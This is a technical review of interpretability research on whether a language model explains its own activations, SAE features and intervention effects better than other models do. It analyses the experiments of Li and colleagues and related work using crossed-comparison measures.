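# Whether a language model decodes its own activations better than other models can

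## What does it mean for a model to decode its own activations, and how is an advantage measured?

Language models can learn to describe what happens inside a language model. A researcher runs one model, the target, on some text and records some of the numbers it computes (its activations). The researcher then feeds these to a second model, the decoder, where words would normally go, and asks it a question about them. The decoder could be any language model, but almost everyone starts from a copy of the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that this usually works better than starting from another model.

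Whether the copy has an advantage matters for two reasons. Auditors need to know whether each new model requires a decoder made from that model, or whether one good decoder can work for many. And if a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack, its account of itself deserves more weight than an outsider's. But the advantage could also have a more mundane cause, such as two copies of a network storing information in the same format.

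### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token position to another, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, so that if h_ℓ is the vector at some position after layer ℓ,

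h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (output of attention in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ).

This running total is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A twelve-token sentence produces 384 activations, or about one and a half million numbers.

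A single number in an activation is usually hard to interpret on its own, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have more success interpreting directions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to be active on a recognisable kind of input, and its strength in a given activation is the dot product of the two vectors. For example, suppose a toy model has three numbers per vector, and the feature is v = (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the activation at the word "Paris" is (2, 0.5, 1), the feature's strength there is 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If the activation at "table" is (−0.3, 2, 0.4), the strength is −0.24 + 0 + 0.24 = 0. If the feature is also strong at "Tokyo" and "NYC", "city names" would be a fair description of it.

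To find many such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation h as a weighted sum of directions, called features: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds the weights. Training keeps almost all the weights at zero. For the activation at "Paris", the SAE might give a large weight to "city names", a smaller one to something like "French things", and zero to most other features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 times the number of dimensions. Automated pipelines have written short labels for these features based on the texts that activate them. Experimenters can use the labels as an answer key, though an imperfect one, and Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may play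 no causal part in what the model does.

### Putting a vector where a word would go

A transformer's first layer receives a prompt as a sequence of vectors, so a researcher can put a vector from somewhere else into the sequence. The first versions of this idea involved no training. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) gave a model a prompt containing a placeholder token and a request to repeat or summarise the previous message. As the model processed the prompt, they replaced the placeholder's vector at an early layer with the activation they wanted to read. The model then answered as though the activation had been the message. They took the activation from one layer and inserted it at another, hypothesising that layers share roughly the same format because they all add to one residual stream.

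A model decoding an activation tends to finish any sentence it starts, so its answer may include content that wasn't in the activation. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation decoded as a sentence about Mount Everest being a popular tourist attraction, where perhaps only "Mount Everest" was in the activation and the rest was ordinary continuation. To address this, they scored each word of the answer by how much inserting the activation raised its probability.

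Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized this method in *Patchscopes*. The experimenter chooses a prompt, a position in it, a layer, a model to run it on, and a function f that maps the activation into that model's vector space. One of their prompts lists words that repeat themselves ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?") and puts the activation at the question mark, which encourages the model to name whatever the vector stands for. If the target model decodes its own activation, f can leave the vector unchanged, but if another model decodes it, f has to translate. The method therefore allowed cross-decoding from the start, in the hope that a stronger model might explain a weaker one more fully. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of the Vicuna model to read activations from the 7-billion-parameter version. They also warned that the layers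 after the insertion can add information that the activation never contained. For example, inserting the activation for "France" at X in "The capital of X is" may well produce "Paris", but this shows only that the activation and the later layers together lead to "Paris".

A model that wasn't trained to read inserted vectors can give worse answers simply because it has never processed one in the middle of a prompt. Its answers also depend on the vector's magnitude, so much that Li and colleagues, who used SelfIE as a baseline, tried five scalings of each vector and kept the best answer.

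Training the decoder to answer questions about activations deals with much of this. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built a dataset of activations with questions and answers about them. For each entry, they gave the target model an instruction, such as to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, and recorded its activations. They then paired the activations with a question about how the assistant will write and an answer describing the self-satisfied tone. Fine-tuning on many such entries teaches the decoder to answer from the activations, because the instruction is not in its prompt.

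Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the recipe. Their decoder's prompt gives the layer number, then one question mark for each activation, then a question in English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the decoder's second layer, they add each activation v to the vector h already present at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h, so an activation of length 400 is inserted with length 10 if the placeholder vector has length 10. This gives vectors from different layers and sources a comparable strength, but discards any information their lengths carried. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words just before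 or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, took ten hours on one H100 chip.

A good answer from such a decoder can still mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a "text-inversion" confound, in which a decoder reconstructs the text that the target was reading and then answers from that text. The score then measures reconstruction plus reading comprehension, and an advantage for the copy would show only that it reconstructs better. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on activation oracles, raises a related worry. A target's activations may encode several facts about a user without encoding the conclusion that the user is Irish. A trained decoder could infer that conclusion itself and report it as something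 the target had encoded.

### In what sense the decoder is the "same" model

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a trained decoder is no longer quite the model it explains. Li and colleagues keep the target model fixed and train only a copy, and they acknowledge that their work is "self-explaining" in a looser sense. Karvonen and colleagues also record activations only from the original model, not from the copy being trained to read them. If researchers instead trained one model to explain its own current state, every training step would change what it has to explain, and they would have to keep regenerating the correct answers.

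In this report, self-decoding therefore means that the decoder *started* as a copy of the target. Cross-decoding means that it started as a different model, which can be more or less similar to the target. Llama-3-8B has exactly the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and a very similar training history. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the same family but has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so it can't take an activation from the 8B model directly. Li and colleagues handle this mismatch by putting a linear projection, a matrix that converts one vector size to the other, in front of the decoder. In the simplest version, they initialize the projection randomly and train it along with everything else, so the cross-decoder has to learn the conversion as well as the decoding task.

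In these experiments, the two decoders receive the same vector, so the copy has no input that the outsider lacks. If the copy does better, the reason must be that its weights let it decode the vector more accurately. This is quite different from the ordinary idea of a private view of one's own mind, so "privileged access" needs a careful definition.

### Three definitions of privileged access

Philosophers use the term for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example: a person knows they are hungry without checking any evidence, while others have to rely on facial expressions, remarks or measurements. Three attempts to apply the idea to language models matter for decoding.

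Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. The hypothesis sets no explicit limit on model size or compute, so another model that was more accurate because it was nine times larger would count against it.

*Introspective Interpretability*, an MIT essay by the first author of that paper, gives a stricter definition (Li, 2024; the printed year must be a mistake, since the essay discusses work from late 2025). A model M1 has privileged access to itself if its explanations fit M1 better than another model M2's explanations do, when M2 has equivalent training, equivalent computation when answering, and access to M1's inputs and outputs. The fit must also be causal, meaning that a change in how M1 behaves should change how M1 describes itself. Li equalises the resources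 to rule out self-simulation. If M1 answers a question about itself by running itself on an example and observing the output, M2 could run M1 on the same example and observe the same output, so M1 has no privileged access.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" notion on which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the reading, and the person correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but they argue that this isn't introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. They instead require that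 the process give information about internal states more reliably than *any* process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

The definitions differ mostly in what the self-decoder is compared with. If a self-decoder scores 75 and an outside model scores 70 after the same training, Li and colleagues' hypothesis holds. The MIT definition also depends on whether the outside model could see the target's inputs and outputs, and in many decoding tests it sees only the vector. Suppose a lookup table, which finds the most similar labeled feature and copies its label, scores 78 with a tiny fraction of the computation. The table doesn't change the result under the first two definitions, which compare only models, but it rules out privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition. An outside model that scores 80 with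 ten times the computation doesn't rule out an advantage under either of the two definitions that take account of resources.

Song and colleagues' definition seems the best suited to deciding whether self-reports are worth having, since an auditor does not care whether an alternative that needs less computation is a language model. But an advantage under this definition is nearly impossible to establish, because no experiment can try every such alternative. Decoding experiments mostly test the first definition, with some control over training and model size.

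Aoki and colleagues add a requirement that concerns the test questions more than the models being compared. For what they call strict privileged access, the model must be able to recover the answer because its internal states encode it, while an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot recover it reliably. Many natural questions fail this requirement. For example, anyone can tell from a film review whether it is positive, so a decoder that gets this right from an activation gives no evidence of special access, whichever model it started from.

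### Measuring the advantage

Let S(E, M) be the score of decoder E on target M, such as the share of correct answers or a rating of how closely its descriptions match the answer key. One measure of self-advantage on target A is S(A, A) − S(B, A), the score of a copy of A minus the score of an outside model B on the same target, data and test. This difference can be positive just because A is the better decoder on any target, perhaps because it writes clearer descriptions or learns faster from the same examples. Comparing S(A, A) with S(A, B) holds the decoder fixed, but A may score higher on itself just because B is harder to explain.

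Crossing two models both ways deals with both problems. The researcher trains four decoders, A on A, A on B, B on A and B on B, and computes

[S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)] / 2.

To see why this works, suppose that each score is the sum of three parts: the decoder's general skill, the target's ease, and a bonus that appears only when the decoder started as a copy of the target. A's skill is added in S(A, A) and subtracted in S(A, B), so it cancels. B's skill and the ease of each target cancel in the same way. Only the two bonuses remain, and dividing by two gives their average. This is also the average of the two simple comparisons, one on each target.

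With invented scores, where A is much the stronger decoder:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder starts as A | 80 | 70 |
| Decoder starts as B | 60 | 64 |

Decoder A wins on both targets. Someone who looked only at target A would report a self-advantage of 20 points, and someone who looked only at target B would report that the outsider beats the copy by 6. The crossed measure gives a self-advantage of (80 + 64 − 70 − 60) / 2 = 7 points. Decoder A is also more skilled, scoring 13 points higher than B on average. The copy's lead is therefore 7 + 13 = 20 points on target A and 7 − 13 = −6 on target B, where the copy loses despite its self-advantage because it is the less skilled decoder.

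The formula has several limits. It assumes that the parts add up, which fails near the top of a scale, where a strong decoder has no room left to show a bonus. It also averages over the two models, so bonuses of 14 and 0 give the same result as two bonuses of 7, and it helps to look at all four scores. The result depends on which models are paired, and A's may be near zero with a closely related model but large with an unrelated one. The most awkward limit is that the subtraction doesn't remove a handicap that affects only the cross-decoders. If both cross-decoders have to learn a projection from scratch and the copies do not, the difficulty of learning it lowers S(A, B) and S(B, A) together, and the formula counts this as self-advantage.

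Few studies fill in all four cells. Li and colleagues did so for their two tasks on the effects of interventions. For their third task, describing features, they compared several decoders on a fixed target.

### Four possible causes

A positive number from the crossed comparison would not show where the advantage comes from. The literature suggests four possible sources, and more than one could contribute in the same experiment.

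- Matching representations: the copy already uses the same directions for the same concepts, so it can read the target's vectors with little or no translation.
- Shared knowledge: the copy has learned the same facts and associations as the target, and can fill in correctly what the activation only hints at.
- Simulating one's own answer: given the target's prompt, the copy can work out what it would itself reply and report that, which may be how a model comes to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour, a result of Binder and colleagues (2025) that *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts.
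- Self-knowledge: the model carries information about its own workings, over and above what it knows about the world, and draws on it when it explains an activation.

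## Does a model describe its own features better than other models do?

When trained on the same labels, Llama-3.1-8B describes its own features somewhat better than Qwen3-8B describes them, but no better than Llama-3-8B, its near-identical predecessor. Both findings come from an experiment by Li and colleagues, first released in November 2025 and revised in February 2026. Later studies have mostly trained models to describe their own features without checking whether another model could do as well, so the evidence comes largely from this one experiment.

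### How the decoders learned

The target was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Its features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the residual stream after each layer. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Neuronpedia had no features for layer 3, which left 31 layers. Li and colleagues set aside 50 features from each for testing, 1,550 in total.

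A training example consists of a question, a vector and a label. The question asks, in one of several wordings, what the vector means at a given layer. The vector v goes into the prompt between two marker tokens, at the embedding layer, just before the model's first layer. For a feature such as "city names", the decoder has to produce those words from v and the layer number alone. Training minimises

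L = −E[ log p(label | Π_ℓ v, ℓ) ]

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the label, E is the average over features and layers, and Π_ℓ is a matrix that converts vectors from layer ℓ of the target into the decoder's format.

The copy, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B need no conversion, so for them Π_ℓ v is v. Qwen3-8B had to learn a separate conversion matrix for each layer, starting from random values. Li and colleagues attribute the need for these matrices to a mismatch in vector size, but their appendix lists both models at 4,096 numbers per vector. Qwen might have done no better without the matrices, since there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same direction for the same concept. Still, each matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the 31 matrices add about 520 million numbers that Qwen had to learn and the copy did not.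 Even in a crossed comparison, this handicap would show up as self-advantage.

### How the descriptions were scored

For one score, a judge model (GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI) rates how similar the decoder's description is to the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

The other score measures whether the description predicts when the feature is active. A separate language model, the simulator, reads the description and a text, and estimates the feature's strength at each token. The score is

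average over texts x of corr_t( a(x, t), â(x, t) )

where a(x, t) is the feature's actual strength at token t, â(x, t) is the simulator's estimate, and corr_t is the Pearson correlation across the tokens of the text, which runs from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose the text is "go visit NYC soon" and the actual strengths are 0.1, 0.3, 2.2 and 0.2. Given the description "city names", the simulator might estimate 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The correlation is almost exactly 1, because correlation ignores scale. Given "travel", it might estimate 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.03. The simulator score involves no comparison with the label, but it isn't wholly independent of Neuronpedia, because Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels.

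Besides the held-out features, the decoders were tested on two kinds of vector that were absent from training. The first was full activations from the target as it read ordinary web text. These mix many things, whereas an SAE feature is meant to stand for one. The second was differences between two activations. For example, subtracting the activation on "Rome is the capital of" from the one on "Paris is the capital of" leaves whatever the change of city altered. Neither kind comes with a label, so only the simulator can score the descriptions.

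The comparison also included two baselines. In SelfIE, the untrained target decodes its own vectors. The other baseline, a lookup table, finds the training feature with the largest dot product with v, either across all layers or only within v's layer, and copies its label.

### A lead over Qwen, but not over Llama-3-8B

Li and colleagues multiply all scores by 100. The standard errors are one point or less.

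| Decoder | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Lookup table, all layers | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Lookup table, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
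| Untrained SelfIE | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

On held-out features, the copy scores 5.9 points higher than Qwen with the judge and 4.5 points higher with the simulator. These gaps are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test features. They are still modest, since Qwen scores about nine tenths as high as the copy on either measure and comfortably higher than the lookup tables.

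Llama-3-8B is within a point of the copy in every column and slightly ahead in two. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' hypothesis that models explain their own computations more accurately than other models do. They accurately describe the table as showing that a model's features are best explained by itself and its variants, but their summary omits the variants. Barez and colleagues infer from such results that the target already encodes much of what a decoder needs to interpret its activations. That seems right, but Llama-3-8B evidently encodes it too. Llama-3-8B also uses the same amount of computation as the copy, so on this task the copy fails Song and colleagues' test for privileged access, which requires beating every outside process that uses equal or less computation.

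The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 2 to 3 points below the copy on the three simulator columns. Llama-3.1-70B, with nine times the parameters, trailed the copy in most columns, by a margin that depended heavily on how its conversion matrices were initialized. With the better initialization, it matched the copy's simulator score on held-out features (45.2 against 45.1) but fell well behind on the other two kinds of vector. When Li and colleagues trained the copy with LoRA instead of adjusting all its weights, its simulator scores were slightly higher (45.6, 50.6 and 34.0), so a copy can do this well with only a limited change to its weights.

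The copy also makes little use of the layer number it is given. When Li and colleagues removed the number from 100 test prompts or replaced it with a wrong one, about three quarters of the words in the descriptions stayed the same. This suggests that the copy mostly treats v as a direction whose meaning doesn't depend on the layer, and doesn't work out what the feature does at a particular stage of the computation.

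### The gap on unfamiliar vectors

The copy beats Qwen by 4.5 points on held-out features, but by 28.6 on full activations and 19.7 on activation differences. On full activations, Qwen scores 21.1, less than half of what Llama-3.1-8B scores without training. Reusing the nearest feature's label works better than the trained Qwen decoder.

Qwen's matrices were trained only to convert SAE features and may not convert anything else correctly, so it would be a mistake to read the larger gap as a purer measure of self-knowledge. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* that such a matrix can generalise badly even when a model decodes itself. They froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a small function that transforms each vector before insertion. The simplest useful version multiplies the vector by one learned number and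 adds a learned vector, which makes 4,097 trainable numbers. The most flexible version replaces the single number with a full matrix.

On labels for Llama Scope features, the full matrix reached a loss of 0.64 on the training features but 1.74 on held-out ones. The simple version had a loss of 1.79 on held-out features and almost the same loss on the training features. Pepper and colleagues conclude that the full matrix had in effect learned a lookup table. The full matrix also transferred poorly. Pepper and colleagues trained both versions on vectors for Wikipedia topics, used them to get descriptions of Llama Scope features, and had the model write short texts to match each description. With the full matrix, 22% of these texts activated the right feature, compared with 39% with the simple version.

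Nobody has checked whether Qwen's matrices failed in this way, but they are full matrices and were trained on similar labels. Such a failure would explain why Qwen's score drops sharply just where the vectors stop resembling the training set. The held-out gap of about 5 points therefore seems the better estimate of how much worse an outside model does once it has learned to decode the vectors. An auditor who trained an outside decoder on SAE features in this way and then used it on ordinary activations would face the gap of 20 to 30 points.

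### The gap when labels are scarce

Li and colleagues also trained decoders on smaller shares of the data. With 0.8% of the training set, or 1,024 features per layer, the copy reached 71% of its final judge score and Qwen reached 35%. These scores were roughly 54 and 25 points, so the gap was about 30 points with little data and 6 with all of it. Across the different scores and test sets, the copy reached 71 to 89% of its final performance and Qwen reached 24 to 66%. Qwen needed between 1,000 and 10,000 features per layer to overtake a Llama-3.1-8B with no decoder training.

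In the MIT essay, Li gives a plausible reason why a copy of the model would have an advantage. It can work in the format it already uses and reuse its machinery for understanding language, whereas a different model first has to learn how that format maps to its own. Pepper and colleagues' results with a frozen model support the claim about the copy. The fixed vector in their transformation accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss. Because that vector is the same for every feature, it can't carry information about any particular one, and it seems mainly to set the kind of answer the model gives. The frozen model must therefore have already been able to read much of the meaning of the feature vectors.

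It is unclear from the curves whether Qwen would eventually catch up. With more examples, the gap should shrink towards zero if Qwen only needs to learn a translation, but level off above zero if the copy has information about itself that Qwen cannot learn from labels. The gap of 6 points at the end of the data is consistent with either explanation, and the number of features in an SAE limits how many examples there can be.

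Labels cost money, and a copy trained on 1,024 examples per layer reaches 93% of the score that the all-layer lookup table reaches with the full set. Li and colleagues describe this as a more than hundredfold saving. That is correct if the full set has 131,000 features per layer, as 32 times the vector size implies. But at one point they give the size of the lookup table as 32,000 features per layer, which would make the saving about thirtyfold.

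### Gemma describes itself better than Llama does, but its sibling does better still

With only one target tested, Llama-3.1-8B could simply be a better decoder than Qwen, whatever the target. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, as the target. The judge's scores were 43.5 for the copy, 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 33.1 for the better of the two lookup tables, and 24.1 for untrained self-decoding.

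Llama loses its lead when the features belong to another model. It beat the best lookup table by 18 points on its own features, but by little more than 1 on Gemma's. These results are consistent with a self-advantage but don't prove one. Differences in general decoding skill could also explain them. If Gemma is the best decoder, Llama the second best and Qwen the worst, Llama would beat Qwen on Llama's features and lose to Gemma on Gemma's. To rule this out, someone would have to train Gemma on Llama's features, or both Llama and Qwen on Qwen's. Li and colleagues did run a crossed test of Llama and Qwen on the effects of interventions, and each model did better than the other on its own activations. But an advantage on one task may not carry over to another, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports none for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a crossed test on predicting behaviour.

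The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B decoded the base model better than a copy of the base model did, scoring 57.1, almost 14 points more. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moved its activations slightly away from the base model's but gave it abilities that mattered more. For Llama, the copy did slightly better. An auditor who wants good descriptions of a base model should probably try its instruction-tuned version first. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used instruction-tuned versions in this way for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma result is evidence that general skill at writing descriptions can matter more than being identical to the target, at least among models that share most of their training.

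### A larger outsider on Gemma 3

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Meng and colleagues trained the models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters to describe their own features, using 24,000 labelled features each. The other model in the comparison had 27 billion parameters and had learned from 48,000 of its own features and none of the smaller models'. To let it read the smaller models' vectors, they fitted an adapter, a single matrix that predicts the large model's activations from the small model's on the same ordinary text.

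Their score is the percentage of features for which a judge finds that the description agrees with the Neuronpedia label. They filtered the labels for quality beforehand, with a stricter filter for two of the three test sets.

| Target | Decoder | 1,000 features, normal filter | 1,000 features, strict filter | 200 early-numbered features, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | copy | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
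| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | copy | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |

The 4B copy beats a different model almost seven times its size by 5 to 7 points. The 1B copy loses on all three sets, but each margin is small enough that the choice of test features could explain it. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

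The 27B decoder is much larger and had twice as many labelled features, but it never trained on labels from the model it was describing. If it had, the 4B copy's lead might have shrunk or disappeared. The results suggest that a copy's advantage can make up for a limited gap in general skill, though the comparison doesn't measure that advantage cleanly. The 1B model describes even its own features so poorly that a strong different model reading its vectors through one matrix does about as well.

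Meng and colleagues also confirm that self-decoding needs few labels. Without training, the 27B model's descriptions of its own features agreed with 1.6% of the labels in the normally filtered set. Agreement rose to 36.4% after 1,500 training examples and 52.3% after 48,000. The researchers did not train a different model on the same examples, so their results don't show whether one would have learned more slowly.

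### How good is the answer key?

All of these decoders learned from Neuronpedia's labels, and the judge scores measure agreement with those labels, which are often poor. In Li and colleagues' table, the copy's descriptions predict the activity of held-out features slightly better than the labels do (45.1 against 43.3), even though the copy learned from labels of the same kind.

Neuronpedia's default labels come from the small model GPT-4o-mini, and in a test by He and colleagues they scored lower than labels by stronger models. The score measures how reliably texts written to fit a label activate the feature. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the default labels scored 33.9%, while labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 55.7% and 54.5%. At another layer, the figures were 27.9%, 49.7% and 46.7%. These features came from smaller SAEs than the ones Li and colleagues used, but both sets of default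 labels come from Neuronpedia.

Pepper and colleagues give an example from a different set of SAE features, in which 51 features share the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of the 51, texts written to fit the label activated the feature 2% of the time. Their trained decoder described the same feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and texts written to fit that description activated it every time. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a line fitted through noisy points can be closer to the truth than the points are. On the easier task of recognising which existing texts activate a Llama Scope feature, however, the labels tied with the best trained decoder.

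The judge also makes errors. Li and colleagues compared 200 of its ratings with human ones and found exact agreement on 64%, or 81% with partial credit for near misses. They also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. About 27% were genuine decoder errors. Another 18% concerned features active less than 0.001% of the time, which left too few examples to characterise them. In the rest, either the label was faulty or the judge had rejected a description that was close enough. Li and colleagues stress the 27%, but they classify the rare-feature cases as decoder errors too, which brings the share to 45%. They looked only at failures, so their check doesn't measure how often a decoder earned full marks by reproducing a useless label, as "complete a code snippet" would have done for the feature above.

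These problems probably didn't create the gap between Llama and Qwen. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which is unrelated to either model, and a wrong label lowers both decoders' scores about equally, which tends to shrink a real difference. An inconsistent judge would bias the comparison only if it scored one decoder's style higher, and both decoders learned their style from the same labels. Scoring with the simulator, which never compares a description with a label, gives a gap of similar relative size. The absolute scores are less reliable. A score of 76 mostly reflects how well the copy imitates GPT-4o-mini's summaries, and it remains uncertain how often its descriptions are true of the features.

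## Does a model predict the effects of interventions on itself better than other models do?

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predict the effects of interventions on themselves better than the other model does. Li and colleagues tested each model as both a target and a decoder. The advantage in predicting itself was 8 points when the intervention replaced an activation and 16 points when it removed a hint from a question. But on the first task, a copy of the target keeps at least half of its lead even when it never sees the activation, and the second task involves no activation at all. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from something other than reading activations, most likely the copy's ability to work out what it would answer itself.

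### Swapping in an activation from another sentence

The first task uses activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and observes how the output changes. Given "Paris is the capital of", the target should output "France". Suppose the researcher also runs it on "Rome is the capital of" and replaces the activation at "Paris" in the first run with the activation at "Rome" from the second. If the replacement is in an early layer, the rest of the network processes the sentence as though it were about Rome, and the output may change to "Italy". If it is in one of the last layers, the network has probably already passed the information about Paris to later positions, and the output stays "France".

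Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences like these from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. They added an instruction to answer with one of a few options, such as France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown", and gave both sentences in a pair the same options. To get enough cases in which the output changed, they patched a block of neighbouring layers at once, eight for Llama and nine for Qwen. For a token position t and a block B, they averaged the activations from the second sentence, x′:

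v = (1/|B|) Σ_{ℓ in B} h_{ℓ,t}(x′)

They then wrote v over the activation at position t in every layer of the block while the target processed the first sentence.

The decoder receives v, the first sentence, the patched token and the layer numbers, but not the second sentence. It has to say whether the patch would change the target's output and what the target would answer after the patch, for example that the output would change to "Italy" or remain "France". A reply is fully correct only if both parts are right.

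### Taking away a hint

The second task adds a hint to questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The hint points to a randomly chosen option. For example, a question might ask who the first US president was, with Washington as option A, followed by "Hint: The answer is B". If the target answers B with the hint and A without it, the decoder should reply that removing the hint would change the answer to A. If the target answers A both times, the decoder should reply that the answer would remain A. The Llama model in this task is the instruction-tuned version.

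The decoder sees the question and the hint, but not the target's answer or activations. The task therefore tests whether a model can predict behaviour, although Li and colleagues present it alongside the tasks about internal computations.

Models don't predict the effects of interventions on themselves well unless they are trained to. In one version of the experiment, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on two thirds of the questions, but without this training, Qwen predicted a change on only 0.4% of them.

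### Balancing and scoring

Most patches leave the output unchanged, but patches at certain tokens and layers nearly always change it. A decoder could learn this pattern and score well without using any information about the particular sentence. Li and colleagues therefore sampled the data to get roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged outputs, and limited how often each combination of token and layer appeared. For the hint task, they worded the hint differently for each target model so that both models would produce enough changed and unchanged outputs. Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", while Llama's was "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B".

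The patching data was only partly balanced. With Llama as the target, patching the last token of the subject ("Paris") changed the output in 449 of 478 test items in the first eight layers, but in 21 of 77 in the last eight. Li and colleagues publish such counts for every block of layers and five kinds of token, so the accuracy of a crude rule can be calculated. The rule predicts the outcome that was more common in training, using only the block and whether the patched token belongs to the subject, the relation ("is the capital of"), the original answer or another answer option. It would be right on about 75% of the test items, or 82% if it also used which option was the answer to the second sentence.

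Li and colleagues report three scores, all as percentages:

- Exact match is the share of replies that are entirely correct.
- Content match is the share that name the right answer, whether or not they correctly say that it is a change.
- Has-changed F1 measures only the verdict. For each of the two verdicts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the items that correctly received that verdict, FP the items that wrongly received it, and FN the items that should have received it but did not. The reported score is the average of the two. A decoder that always says "unchanged" on a perfectly balanced test gets 67 for one verdict and 0 for the other, so it scores 33.

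The crude rule scores about 74 on Llama's patching data by this last measure, compared with 77.5 for the trained Llama decoder and 75.1 for the trained Qwen decoder. Both decoders may therefore have learned little about whether a patch matters beyond where patches tend to matter.

### Each copy beats the outsider

The exact-match scores, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.7 points for patching and 1.0 to 1.3 for hints, are:

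| Target | Decoder | Patching | Hint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B (the copy) | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Li and colleagues do not calculate a single self-advantage, but the crossed formula can be applied to their scores:

- Patching: (64.0 + 48.6 − 54.1 − 41.7) / 2 = 8.4 points
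- Hint removal: (83.4 + 63.8 − 58.1 − 56.7) / 2 = 16.2 points

On the patching task, Qwen and Llama are about equally skilled overall, and the copy leads by 9.9 points on Qwen and 6.9 on Llama. On the hint task, Qwen is the better decoder by about 9 points on average, which is why the copy's lead is larger on Qwen (25.3 points) than on Llama (7.1).

This is better evidence of a self-advantage than the feature descriptions, because the copy does better for both models, but it comes from only one pair of models. Li and colleagues did not test Llama-3-8B, which described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as the copy did, so their results don't show whether a close relative would also match the copy here.

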